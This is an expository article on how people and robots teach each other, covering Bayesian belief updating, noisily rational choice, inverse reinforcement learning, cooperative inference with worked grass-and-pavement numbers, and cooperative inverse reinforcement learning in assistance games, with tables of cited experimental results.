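# Teaching between humans and robots as two-way communication

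## The four assumptions behind two-way teaching

Human-robot teaching is the part of robotics that studies how people teach robots skills and preferences, and how robots convey what they know to people. Much of the practical interest is in letting users adapt a robot after it leaves the factory, without an engineer. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, cite robots that people have taught to deliver recreation therapy to older adults, autism therapy to children and customer service in shops. A robot may also show its user a better way to do a task, or move so that the user can tell what it will do next.

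In both directions, the learner sees an action and has to work out what it means. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O’Malley, 2019) gives the example of a robot car following a human driver who slows down. The driver may be teaching the robot car to slow down too, or may be inviting it to pass. The movement looks the same either way, so the right response depends on what the robot car assumes about how this driver communicates.

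### From an action to a belief

The *target*, usually written θ, is what the teacher knows and the learner must find out. The car example has two possible targets, "slow down" and "pass". In other cases, θ may be a goal, a rule for sorting objects, or a *reward function*, which scores states or actions by how good they are for the person. An *action* is anything one party does that the other can observe, such as braking or reaching for a cup. A *demonstration* is behaviour that someone performs so that a learner can observe it. The learner's *belief*, b(θ), is a probability distribution over the possible targets.

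Bayes' rule turns an observed action u into a new belief:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(u | θ)

The last term, the likelihood, is the probability that the person would take action u if θ were the true target. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner does the multiplication for every target and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the robot car starts with a belief of 0.5 in each target, "slow down" and "pass". It assumes that drivers who want it to slow down will slow in 80% of cases, and that drivers who want it to pass will slow in only 40%, since they might wave or pull aside instead. It then sees the car ahead slow. Multiplying each starting belief by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "slow down" and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for "pass". Dividing each product by their sum gives beliefs of 0.67 and 0.33, so the robot car should slow.

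If only the assumption about drivers changes, from 80% and 40% to 30% and 90%, the same observation yields probabilities of 0.25 for "slow down" and 0.75 for "pass", so the robot car should overtake. Both cars apply Bayes' rule correctly and disagree only because they use different models of the driver, at least one of which must be wrong. Researchers call a mismatch between the robot's model of a person and the person's actual behaviour *misspecification*.

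### Noisily rational choice

Designers rarely know these likelihoods for a particular person, so they derive them from a general assumption about how people choose. The most common one holds that people are *noisily rational*: they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, but do not always choose the best one. As a formula,

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

where the value of an action includes the reward that the person can expect afterwards as well as the reward they get at once. The number β sets how reliably the person picks well.

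Suppose a person can carry a tray across a room by three routes, which they value at 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, they take the best route about 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. With β = 3, the figures are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. As β falls to zero, the three routes become equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the probability of taking the best one approaches 100%. Only differences in value affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to the value of every route would leave them unchanged.

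*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) takes this rule from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and describes it as well established in psychology and econometrics. The rule is often called "Boltzmann rationality" or "softmax". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects several justifications for it, including one based on the effort people must spend to find out which option is best. The paper also notes that other models of noisy choice are plausible, such as one often used in marketing research. In that model, random disturbances change how much people value each option, and people then choose the one they value most.

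The rule has another limit that is important for teaching. It describes people who fail to pick the best action, but as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) stresses, it does not by itself describe people who are learning. Someone with a fixed β and fixed values makes the same kinds of mistake on the hundredth day as on the first. β also determines how much a robot infers from one action. If the designer sets it too high, the robot will treat a slip of the hand as strong evidence of a preference.

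### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is near-optimal for it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026, first published in 2016) sets out a Bayesian version. For each candidate reward function, the robot calculates how probable every step of the demonstration would be for a noisily rational person with that reward function, multiplies those probabilities together, and applies Bayes' rule to the product. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero for everything makes every action optimal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) argues that a robot can also learn about the reward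 function from comparisons between options, a push that moves the robot away, or a person's decision to switch it off, by treating each as a noisily rational choice.

The weakest assumption is that the person acts near-optimally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a viewer who is still discovering which films they like and tries many genres before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system that treats every early choice as close to optimal will infer tastes the viewer does not have. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Their proof does not establish how often such errors occur with real people, which is an empirical question.

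### Four models, two directions

So far only the robot has had a model of the other party. In a real lesson the person has one too, and teaching in either direction uses both models. When a person teaches a robot, the person picks examples based on how they think the robot learns, and the robot interprets those examples using its model of how the person teaches. When the robot teaches, it picks motions using its model of how the person learns, and the person interprets them based on their beliefs about what the robot's motions mean.

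Losey and O'Malley name two of the things a robot has to model. A person's *teaching strategy*, φ, is how their actions depend on the target they want to convey. Their *learning strategy*, ψ, is how they interpret the robot's actions when learning from it. What the person believes about how the robot works, learns and decides is usually called their *mental model*. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) write in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* that people tend to project their own experience onto the robot, although its algorithms learn quite differently from a human.

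The table gives one error for each model. The screws and the plate come from Losey and O'Malley, and the coloured tokens come from a puzzle game that Richter and colleagues used. The chair leg adapts an example from *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023).

| Direction | Model | Example of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
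| Person teaches robot | The robot's model of how the person teaches | A person points to a short screw at random. The robot assumes they chose the longest screw that still counts as short. | The robot sets the limit too low and puts some short screws in the box for long ones. |
| Person teaches robot | The person's model of how the robot learns | A person lays out tokens in three colours but only two shapes, and expects the robot to learn that both colours and shapes must differ. | The robot learns only the rule about colours. |
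| Robot teaches person | The robot's model of how the person learns | A robot arm swings wide to signal that it is heading for the plate and not the cup. The person learns more from direct movements. | The person stays unsure for longer about where the arm is going. |
| Robot teaches person | The person's model of what the robot's actions mean | A robot arm shows two ways of carrying a chair leg because it does not know where the leg goes. The person thinks it has trouble with its grip. | The person demonstrates the grip again, and the robot still does not know where to put the leg. |

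The two models in the robot-to-person direction are easy to confuse. In Losey and O'Malley's definition, ψ describes the policy the *person* attributes to the robot, which may differ from the policy the robot follows. A robot with perfect information about its own motions can therefore still teach badly, because it has to predict how the person will interpret them.

Standard learning from demonstration uses only the robot's model of how the person teaches. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) observe in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that inverse reinforcement learning traditionally assumes the expert demonstrates in isolation. Such an expert has no beliefs about the robot, so the person's model of how the robot learns isn't needed. The other two models are also unnecessary, because the robot only watches and sends no message for it to design or the person to interpret. This simplification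 is reasonable when a robot car learns from recordings of ordinary traffic, where the drivers weren't trying to teach, but it is much harder to defend when the demonstrator is standing next to the robot and trying to teach it something.

Research habits have reinforced this simplification. *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (Gombolay, 2024) describes modern learning frameworks as typically one-way, from human to robot. Habibian and colleagues found that the people who design learning algorithms have often worked separately from those who design robots' displays, sounds and haptic signals. Work on explanation has the opposite gap. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) notes that in most systems that explain themselves, the user's input changes the explanations but rarely the decisions.

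Studying the two directions separately is a problem because what the robot shows changes what the person teaches next. In the two-car example, the human driver might want the robot car to pass. Using the 80% and 40% figures, the robot car believes "slow down" with probability 0.67 and slows. The driver takes this for hesitation and slows further to make the invitation clearer. The robot car applies Bayes' rule again, and its belief in "slow down" rises from 0.67 to 0.80. The driver's correction has made the error worse because the robot car treated a response to its own behaviour as independent evidence about the target.

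Something like this happens with real teachers. Citing earlier experiments, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) report in *Teaching is a Process* that people use feedback to communicate what they want, rather than as a reward in the algorithm's sense, and alter their signals to compensate for a robot's errors. They considered this effect so strong that they studied how people would prefer to teach by having 34 participants watch videos of learning robots without being able to intervene. People also adapt their teaching to robots that only appear to learn. In a review of 20 papers, Dallas and colleagues discuss three studies in which robots had scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness, and people still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing when demonstrating. Losey and O'Malley's method lets a robot infer an individual's strategy during the task, but assumes that the robot's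 behaviour doesn't change that strategy. They suggest ways to relax this assumption.

### Literal, pedagogic and pragmatic

A person who knows that a robot is learning may act differently from one who just wants the job done. Ho and colleagues call this the difference between *showing* and *doing*. In their example, someone cooking a chicken for dinner works efficiently and avoids contaminating the other food, while someone teaching a novice might make a point of washing their hands thoroughly where the novice can see, to show that raw meat must not touch the other ingredients.

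Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish two kinds of person and the robot that expects each. A *literal human* acts to do the task well, without regard to what the robot will infer. A *literal robot* interprets actions as if the person were only doing the task. A *pedagogic human* chooses actions partly for what a literal robot will learn from them. A *pragmatic robot* expects this and interprets actions as chosen to inform it. Milli and Dragan call this a "pedagogic robot". Other researchers, including Fisac and colleagues, use "pragmatic", a term from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener asks why a speaker chose these words and not others. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot cooperate to maximize a shared reward that only the human knows. The person then has a practical reason to be pedagogic, because a better-informed robot gives better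 help.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot initially thinks both possibilities are equally likely, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot reasons that the person would always do this if grass were forbidden and half the time if it were allowed, so it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pragmatic robot reasons that the person would have crossed the grass if it were allowed, so it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden.

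Each reading is correct if the person is the kind it assumes. A pragmatic robot infers too much from a literal person's choice, which may have been random, and a literal robot infers too little from a pedagogic person's deliberate signal.

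## How a teacher and a learner reason about each other

In the grass-and-pavement example, seeing someone take the pavement leaves a literal robot two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden and a pragmatic robot completely sure. The pragmatic robot is certain only because it assumes a perfect teacher, who crosses the grass every time it is allowed. A real teacher who wants to be informative might cross it only most of the time, so the robot should be a little less than certain. A teacher who knows how the robot reasons can then adjust their choice of examples again. *Cooperative inference* describes this process mathematically, with the teacher choosing examples based on what the learner will infer from them and the learner taking into account how the teacher chooses.

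### Where examples come from

The likelihood in Bayes' rule depends on how an example was chosen. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, observed that most theories of learning had treated examples as more or less random. They distinguish two kinds of randomness. Suppose a speaker in a room full of objects has the concept "cat" in mind. In *weak sampling*, the speaker picks any object, perhaps a desk, and states whether it is a cat. Every object is equally likely to be picked whatever the concept, so the learner can only rule out concepts that contradict the label. In *strong sampling*, the speaker picks at random among the cats. If two of the ten animals in the room are cats, a particular cat has probability 1/2 of being picked under "cat" and 1/10 under "animal", so a learner shown that cat should lean towards the narrower concept.

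Many examples may be equally true of a concept, but some do more to rule out other concepts a learner might confuse it with. A helpful teacher prefers those examples, so the choice depends on the alternatives as well as the target concept. A learner who knows the teacher chooses this way can draw stronger conclusions than random examples would support.

Shafto and colleagues turned this into two linked problems. With the symbols used so far, they are:

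P_learner(θ | a) ∝ P_teacher(a | θ) × P(θ)

P_teacher(a | θ) ∝ P_learner(θ | a) × P(a)

The first line is ordinary Bayesian updating. In the second, the teacher chooses each example with probability proportional to how strongly the learner would then believe in the true target. P(a) is how readily the teacher would use that example before considering the target, and it drops out if it is the same for every example. Each line depends on the other's result. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) write the equations in this form in *Optimal Cooperative Inference* and credit the method of solving them to earlier work by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths. The method starts with a guess about how one party behaves, calculates the other's response, uses that response to recalculate the first party's behaviour, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

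### The grass and the pavement, round by round

The reasoning starts with a literal person, who takes the pavement with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed. A literal learner who considers both rules equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement, believes "forbidden" with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

A person who takes that learner into account chooses each path in proportion to how strongly it would lead the learner to believe the truth. If grass is allowed, the learner's belief in the truth would be 1/3 after seeing the person take the pavement and 1 after seeing them cross the grass, so the person takes the pavement with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. If grass is forbidden, crossing it would give the learner no belief in the truth, so the person still always takes the pavement. A learner who expects this person to choose this way, and sees them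 take the pavement, believes that grass is forbidden with probability 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

In the second round, the person compares a belief of 1/5 with a belief of 1, and takes the pavement with probability (1/5) / (1/5 + 1) = 1/6. The learner's belief is then 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 6/7. A third round gives 1/8 for the person and 8/9 for the learner.

| Rounds of mutual reasoning | Chance of taking the pavement if grass is allowed | Learner's belief in "forbidden" after seeing pavement | Gain in percentage points |
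|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 (66.7%) | |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 (80.0%) | 13.3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 (85.7%) | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 (88.9%) | 3.2 |

The gains shrink because the teacher has less to fix each round. The learner's remaining doubt comes entirely from the chance that someone who may walk on the grass takes the pavement anyway. At first that choice is quite misleading, so the teacher halves its probability. Once the learner reads pavement as "forbidden", the teacher already avoids it most of the time, and a further round removes only a small part of a small probability. The odds run 2 to 1, 4 to 1, 6 to 1, 8 to 1. Each round adds the same amount to the odds, but equal increases in the odds raise the probability by less and less. It takes 49 rounds to push the belief above 99%, and no finite number of rounds brings it to 100%.

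The perfect teacher in Milli and Dragan's version gets there in one round by always picking the best example. An intermediate teacher favours better examples more than proportionally, which can be modelled by raising the learner's beliefs to a power before comparing them. With a power of 2, the person in the first round takes the pavement with probability (1/9) / (1/9 + 1) = 1/10, and the learner's belief rises to 10/11, or 91%.

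### Rows, columns and what the reasoning settles on

The calculation can be written as a table with a row for each example and a column for each target. With equal priors, the learner divides each row by its total so that its beliefs after seeing an example sum to 1. The teacher divides each column by its total so that the probabilities of choosing each example for a given target sum to 1. Cooperative inference alternates these two steps. Yang and colleagues recognised this as a procedure that the mathematicians Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp had analysed in 1967, which allowed the field to use existing theorems.

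*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to unequal priors and connected it with *optimal transport*, the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. In teaching, the teacher moves probability instead of earth, from targets onto examples. Using an example for a target counts as more effort when the learner would be unlikely to recover that target from it. The alternating procedure minimizes the total effort, with a built-in preference for plans that leave some randomness in the teacher's choices.

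Yang and colleagues proved that the alternation always settles when there are as many examples as targets and each target can be paired with a different example consistent with it. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, showed that neither condition is needed. The alternation settles for any table in which every example fits at least one target and every target has at least one fitting example.

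However, the teacher and learner can settle without understanding each other. Yang and colleagues measure success by the average probability that the learner infers the teacher's target. They prove that, with equally many examples and targets, this average reaches 1 exactly when there is only one way to pair each target with its own consistent example. The grass example meets this condition because "forbidden" can only pair with the pavement, which leaves crossing the grass for "allowed". When two targets fit the same two examples equally well, further reasoning cannot break the tie, and the teacher and learner would need a convention from somewhere else. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto give a case with three targets, two of them tied in this way, where the average stays at 2/3 even with unlimited reasoning.

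A second example from Yang and colleagues shows how much the extra rounds can help. A rule labels the positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 "minus" below some threshold and "plus" from the threshold upwards, and the threshold is 1, 2 or 3. The teacher has only three possible lessons, each of which gives 0 as minus and one of the other positions as plus. The best lesson for each threshold is the one that gives that position as plus. A literal learner who hears "2 is plus" cannot exclude a threshold of 1, and "3 is plus" excludes nothing, so on average this learner assigns the right threshold a probability of only 0.611. A learner who thinks about the teacher's alternatives can reason that a teacher with a threshold of 1 would have offered "1 is plus", and so infer from "2 is plus" that the threshold is 2. With full recursion the average rises to 1. The robot that set its limit for short screws too low made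 the same kind of inference about a person who was pointing at random.

How quickly the procedure converges also depends on the structure of the table. In the grass example, the entry for taking the pavement when grass is allowed belongs to no complete pairing, so the procedure has to gradually reduce it to zero. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto note that the procedure converges more slowly on tables with such entries. On tables without them, the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

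### When the two parties start from different tables

So far both parties have used the same starting table, but no person and robot will ever agree that exactly. Some disagreements are harmless. Suppose the robot thinks that people who may walk on the grass take the pavement half the time, while the person thinks they do so one time in ten. After seeing pavement, literal learners with these assumptions would give "forbidden" 67% and 91%. After ten rounds, the figures are 96% and 97%. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto prove more generally that if the procedure reduces an entry to zero, its starting value doesn't affect the final result, as long as that value is positive.

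The other entries have a weaker guarantee, which is that the results get closer together as the two starting tables do. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto work through a table with three examples and three targets. Raising one entry from 1 to 1.5 changes the final probabilities by at most 0.034, but raising a zero to 0.5 changes them by up to 0.155, because it makes a previously impossible pairing possible.

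Replacing a zero probability with even a very small one can matter. Suppose people cut across forbidden grass one time in a hundred. A literal learner's belief in "forbidden" after seeing pavement is then 66.4% instead of 66.7%, but with endless recursion the belief settles at 91% instead of 100%. Lapses would have to be as rare as one in 10,000 for it to reach 99%. A robot designer who writes "never" into the table where "almost never" is true will make the robot overconfident, and more rounds of reasoning will increase the error.

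Wang and colleagues also tested robustness by simulation. They generated random tables of 100 examples by 100 targets, changed 3% of the entries in one party's copy, and measured how often the learner still recovered the target. Full recursion held up better than a single round as the changes grew, and in further simulations its advantage increased with the size of the table. This is because a single-round teacher tailors the lesson to one particular learner, whereas the fully recursive plan is the same for any learner whose way of reading examples derives from the same table. Because the tables were random and not drawn from lessons that people gave, the simulations do not show how large the disagreements are in practice.

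The teacher and learner lose this protection if they favour the best option too strongly. Wang and colleagues describe a table with two equally good pairings. They give the teacher and the learner copies that each differ from it by only 2%, with each copy slightly favouring a different pairing. If both choose roughly in proportion to the values in their tables, the difference does little harm. As they favour the highest value more strongly, each commits to a different pairing, and communication can fail completely. It is therefore risky for a robot to assume that its teacher is perfect.

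The lapses also show that the equations don't fully account for the teacher's own interests. At the 91% limit, the model's teacher crosses *forbidden* grass 9% of the time, nine times as often as at the start. Nobody would teach like that, because a person giving a physical demonstration has to live with its consequences. In the model, the teacher's interest in staying off the grass enters only through the starting table, and every later round depends only on what an example conveys. Wang and colleagues let an example carry a penalty, but the penalty is the same whatever the target.

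### How people teach and learn from examples

People seem to be sensitive to teaching from infancy. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment by Topál and others with 10-month-olds. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A, then moves it to container B in full view. Infants tend to keep searching under A, but they did so significantly less when the adult left out signals of teaching, such as calling the child's name and looking back and forth between the child and the container. One interpretation is that when the adult gave those signals, the infants took the earlier hidings as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

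Shafto and colleagues devised *teaching games* to test the equations on adults. Participants first choose examples to teach a concept they know, then infer a concept from a teacher's examples. Three experiments covered concepts defined by rules, by typical members and by cause and effect, and the researchers report that the model fit behaviour well in all three. In these games, participants chose examples only to teach.

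Ho and colleagues' *Showing versus Doing* comes closer to robotics, because its participants also had a task to perform. In the second of its two experiments, which Milli and Dragan describe in detail, sixty people recruited online moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points per tile), which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. One group just played. Those in the other group were told that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

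Compared with the other group, people who were teaching more often visited several safe colours on their way to the goal and looped repeatedly over safe tiles. This did not help them reach the goal, but it was useful for showing a learner which colours were safe. Ho and colleagues report that people changed their behaviour systematically in both experiments, in line with their model. They also found that standard inverse reinforcement learning, which does not assume the demonstrator is teaching, learned better from the deliberate demonstrations. Milli and Dragan's later reanalysis found no further benefit from having the robot assume it was being taught.

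The same group's 2018 follow-up model, which Milli and Dragan adopt, fixes the flaw that the forbidden grass exposed. At every step, the person receives the ordinary reward for the move plus κ times the increase in a literal observer's belief in the true reward function. The number κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. In the grass example, with grass allowed and the observer undecided, crossing the grass raises the belief in the truth from 1/2 to 1, and taking the pavement lowers it to 1/3. If κ is 3, crossing earns 1.5 extra points and taking the pavement loses half a point, so the person will tend to cross the grass even if it gives up to 2 points less ordinary reward than the pavement. If grass is forbidden, crossing reduces both the ordinary reward and the observer's belief in the truth. The learner infers which reward function would have led someone who cares about both reward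 and teaching to take the observed route.

The experiment can establish only so much about κ in everyday life. Safe tiles carried no penalty, so a detour took participants some time but lost them no points, and they earned money from the learner's success. Someone showing a robot how to unload a dishwasher has to put effort into each extra movement, and may care less about what the robot will do tomorrow.

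In later work on people, Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that a communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. Without it, a pause or a repeated movement has no special significance to the observer. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared demonstrations with language in a cooperative teaching game where teacher and learner could not always see the same aspects of the environment. This mismatch harmed teaching by language more, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. This is an argument for showing over telling when the lesson is simple and the robot's cameras pick up different things than a person's eyes do. Such a mismatch also means that a teacher and a learner can reason well about each other and still differ about what the example was.

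Researchers have modeled people as going through very different numbers of rounds. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the models of Shafto and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues run until the numbers stop changing (full recursion), while most of the models from robotics and linguistics, including Fisac and colleagues', stop after one or two rounds. Data from human listeners only partly distinguish between these models. In one experiment, people heard a speaker say that some of three apples were red and then bet on how many were. Both a one-round model and full recursion correctly predict that listeners take "some" to mean "not all". Number words seem to separate the models better. People understand "two of the apples are red" as exactly two, which full recursion predicts with certainty, whereas one round leaves the listener right only half the time on average. But a listener for whom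 "two" already means "exactly two" would give the same answer without any recursion.

Because each round adds less than the one before, it is hard to measure how many rounds deep people reason. If learners in the grass example said "forbidden" exactly as often as the model predicts, an experimenter would need, by a standard calculation, about 90 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between literal learners and those one round deeper. Telling two rounds from three with the same reliability would take about 900. Real answers would also vary for other reasons. Shafto and colleagues present the model as an account of what a rational teacher and learner would do, which people may only approximate. They do not claim that people work through the rounds in their heads. For a robot, the first round matters most, since it accounts for 13 of the 22 percentage points gained over the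 first three.

### Artificial teachers and learners

When the teacher and learner are both artificial agents, researchers can switch each one's reasoning on and off. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) does this with simulated robot arms that arrange three blocks into 35 possible configurations. Its opening example shows how a demonstration can be ambiguous. The green and red blocks are next to each other, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants blue close to green. If the teacher pushes blue over to green, blue also ends up close to red, so the learner cannot tell which one the teacher intended. Moving green over to blue, away from red, makes the goal clear.

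The researchers trained a literal ("naive") teacher only to reach the goals. The pedagogic teacher got an extra reward whenever the goal could be correctly inferred from its movements, using Bayes' rule with its own policy as the likelihood. In 500 situations with two easily confused goals, the literal teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogic teacher's. Both kinds of learner inferred the teacher's goal from each demonstration, using their own policy as the likelihood. They then received feedback on whether they were right, and practised. The pragmatic learner also got a reward when its own movements revealed the goal it was pursuing.

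With 100 demonstrations for each goal, the averages over five training runs were as follows:

| Teacher | Learner | Infers the right goal | Reaches the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 30.9% | 50.2% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% |

Each change helped by itself, and the change to the learner helped more. The gap between the first and last pairs narrowed with 1,000 demonstrations per goal. The first pair inferred the goal 75.3% of the time and reached it 93.3% of the time, compared with 84.7% and 97.1% for the last pair. This fits the theory, since choosing and interpreting demonstrations carefully should matter most when there are few of them.

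The experiment is an indirect test of cooperative inference, though, because neither agent had a model of the other, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge. The teacher checked what it would itself infer from its movements, and the learner improved by making its own behaviour easier to read. This works when both agents have the same kind of arm, the same set of goals and similar training, because each can then use itself as a model of the other. A person and a robot lack these similarities. The demonstrations described as "few" also numbered 3,500, or 100 for each of the 35 goals, and no pair mastered every goal with fewer.

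## Games in which only the human knows the goal

In cooperative inference, the teacher's only aim is for the learner to reach the right belief. A person working alongside a robot usually wants something else, such as a cooked meal, and the assistance game describes this situation. Most later work builds on the version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

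A robot that infers a person's reward function by watching them and then adopts it has two problems. The first is that it may adopt rewards that only make sense for the person. If it watches people in the morning, it may learn that coffee is rewarding, but nobody wants the robot to crave coffee. Giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the *person's* reward, whatever that turns out to be, solves this. The second problem is harder to fix, because inverse reinforcement learning leaves no room for showing the robot something instead of just doing the task. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might stop to show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the steam button does.

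### What the game consists of

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the definition with an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person acts first and can make only two items. The robot then makes many more without further guidance.

| Part of the game | Meaning | Office supplies |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | The person's stock of paperclips and staples, and the round |
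| A_H | The human's actions | Make 2 paperclips, 2 staples, or 1 of each |
| A_R | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the stock |
| Θ | The possible targets θ | Numbers from 0 to 1 that set how much the person values paperclips relative to staples |
| R | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
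| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting states and targets | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | A discount factor from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less | 1, so later items count in full |

The person knows θ from the start and the robot does not, although both know the probabilities in P₀. At each step, both see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. Because they share the reward, the person has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, although the definition requires neither.

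### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. A literal human, whom the paper calls an expert, makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects an expert can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It has no more chances to learn, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is to act on the average of its belief, which is 0.25. It makes 90 staples, and the person gets 45.9 points. If the person had made one of each, they would have lost 0.02 points at the start, but the robot would have inferred that θ was 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50 points, which is 4.1 more.

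A robot can take this into account. When both parties respond as well as possible to each other, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, two plans are worth the same. One of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51 in total, and two staples, followed by 90 more, are worth 92 × (1 − θ). An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

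The example proves that acting like an expert may not be the best way to teach a robot, even if the robot assumes its teacher is an expert. People who understand such a robot therefore have a reason to violate its assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this from experienced users.

They then simulated a larger case, in which a robot learns to navigate a grid. The reward of each cell depended on how close it was to several landmarks. For the first half of the time, a simulated human steered while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random cell and acted on the reward function it had inferred. In one condition, the human acted as an expert. In the other, the human chose the path with the highest score on this rule:

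score = reward along the path − η × (mismatch)²

The mismatch is the difference between how much time the path spends near each landmark and how much the robot would expect from someone with the true reward function. The number η sets how much the human cares about informing the robot. In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The instructive path visited both good areas, and the robot inferred a more accurate map from it.

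Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 landmarks, instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, including *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. However, the simulated human knew which algorithm the robot was using, and few real users would know that.

A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfection is also hard to teach, because many reward functions have the same best path and the human has no way to show which one is correct.

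### Planning over the robot's beliefs

When two partners have different information, the known general methods for finding the best pair of policies take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Assistance games are easier to solve because θ is the only private information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the two-player game into a problem for one decision-maker, a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that covers every possible goal, such as "if you want soup, prepare tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, prepare bread". The person follows the part of the rule that matches their goal. Because the coordinator knows the rule, the person's action reveals something about θ. The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision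 process*, or POMDP, the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state of the world and its current belief about θ, without remembering the whole history.

However, the coordinator must choose among 2,187 options at every step. Three possible human actions and six recipes give 3⁶ = 729 rules, each of which can be combined with any of three robot actions. The coordinator is also hypothetical. The solution describes the best that two parties could do if they agreed on everything in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow it.

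Fisac and colleagues replaced the perfectly rational human with a noisily rational one. The value of an action, Q, is now the total reward the team can expect after it, including any help the robot gives because of what it has just learned. The calculation is circular because the robot's new belief depends on how likely the human was to take the action for each θ, those probabilities depend on Q, and Q depends on the robot's new belief. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step and, at each step, look for values and beliefs that are consistent with each other. Cooperative inference has a similar circularity, but here correcting a misunderstanding is worthwhile only if it would affect the task.

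The test case is a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toast and chopped spinach. Only the robot can purée and toast. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A literal robot fails to work out the goal. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and makes soup. The human acts the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets those actions.

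They also ran a version with four recipes and compared how often a literal pair and a pedagogic-pragmatic pair cooked the right meal:

| Reliability of the human | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

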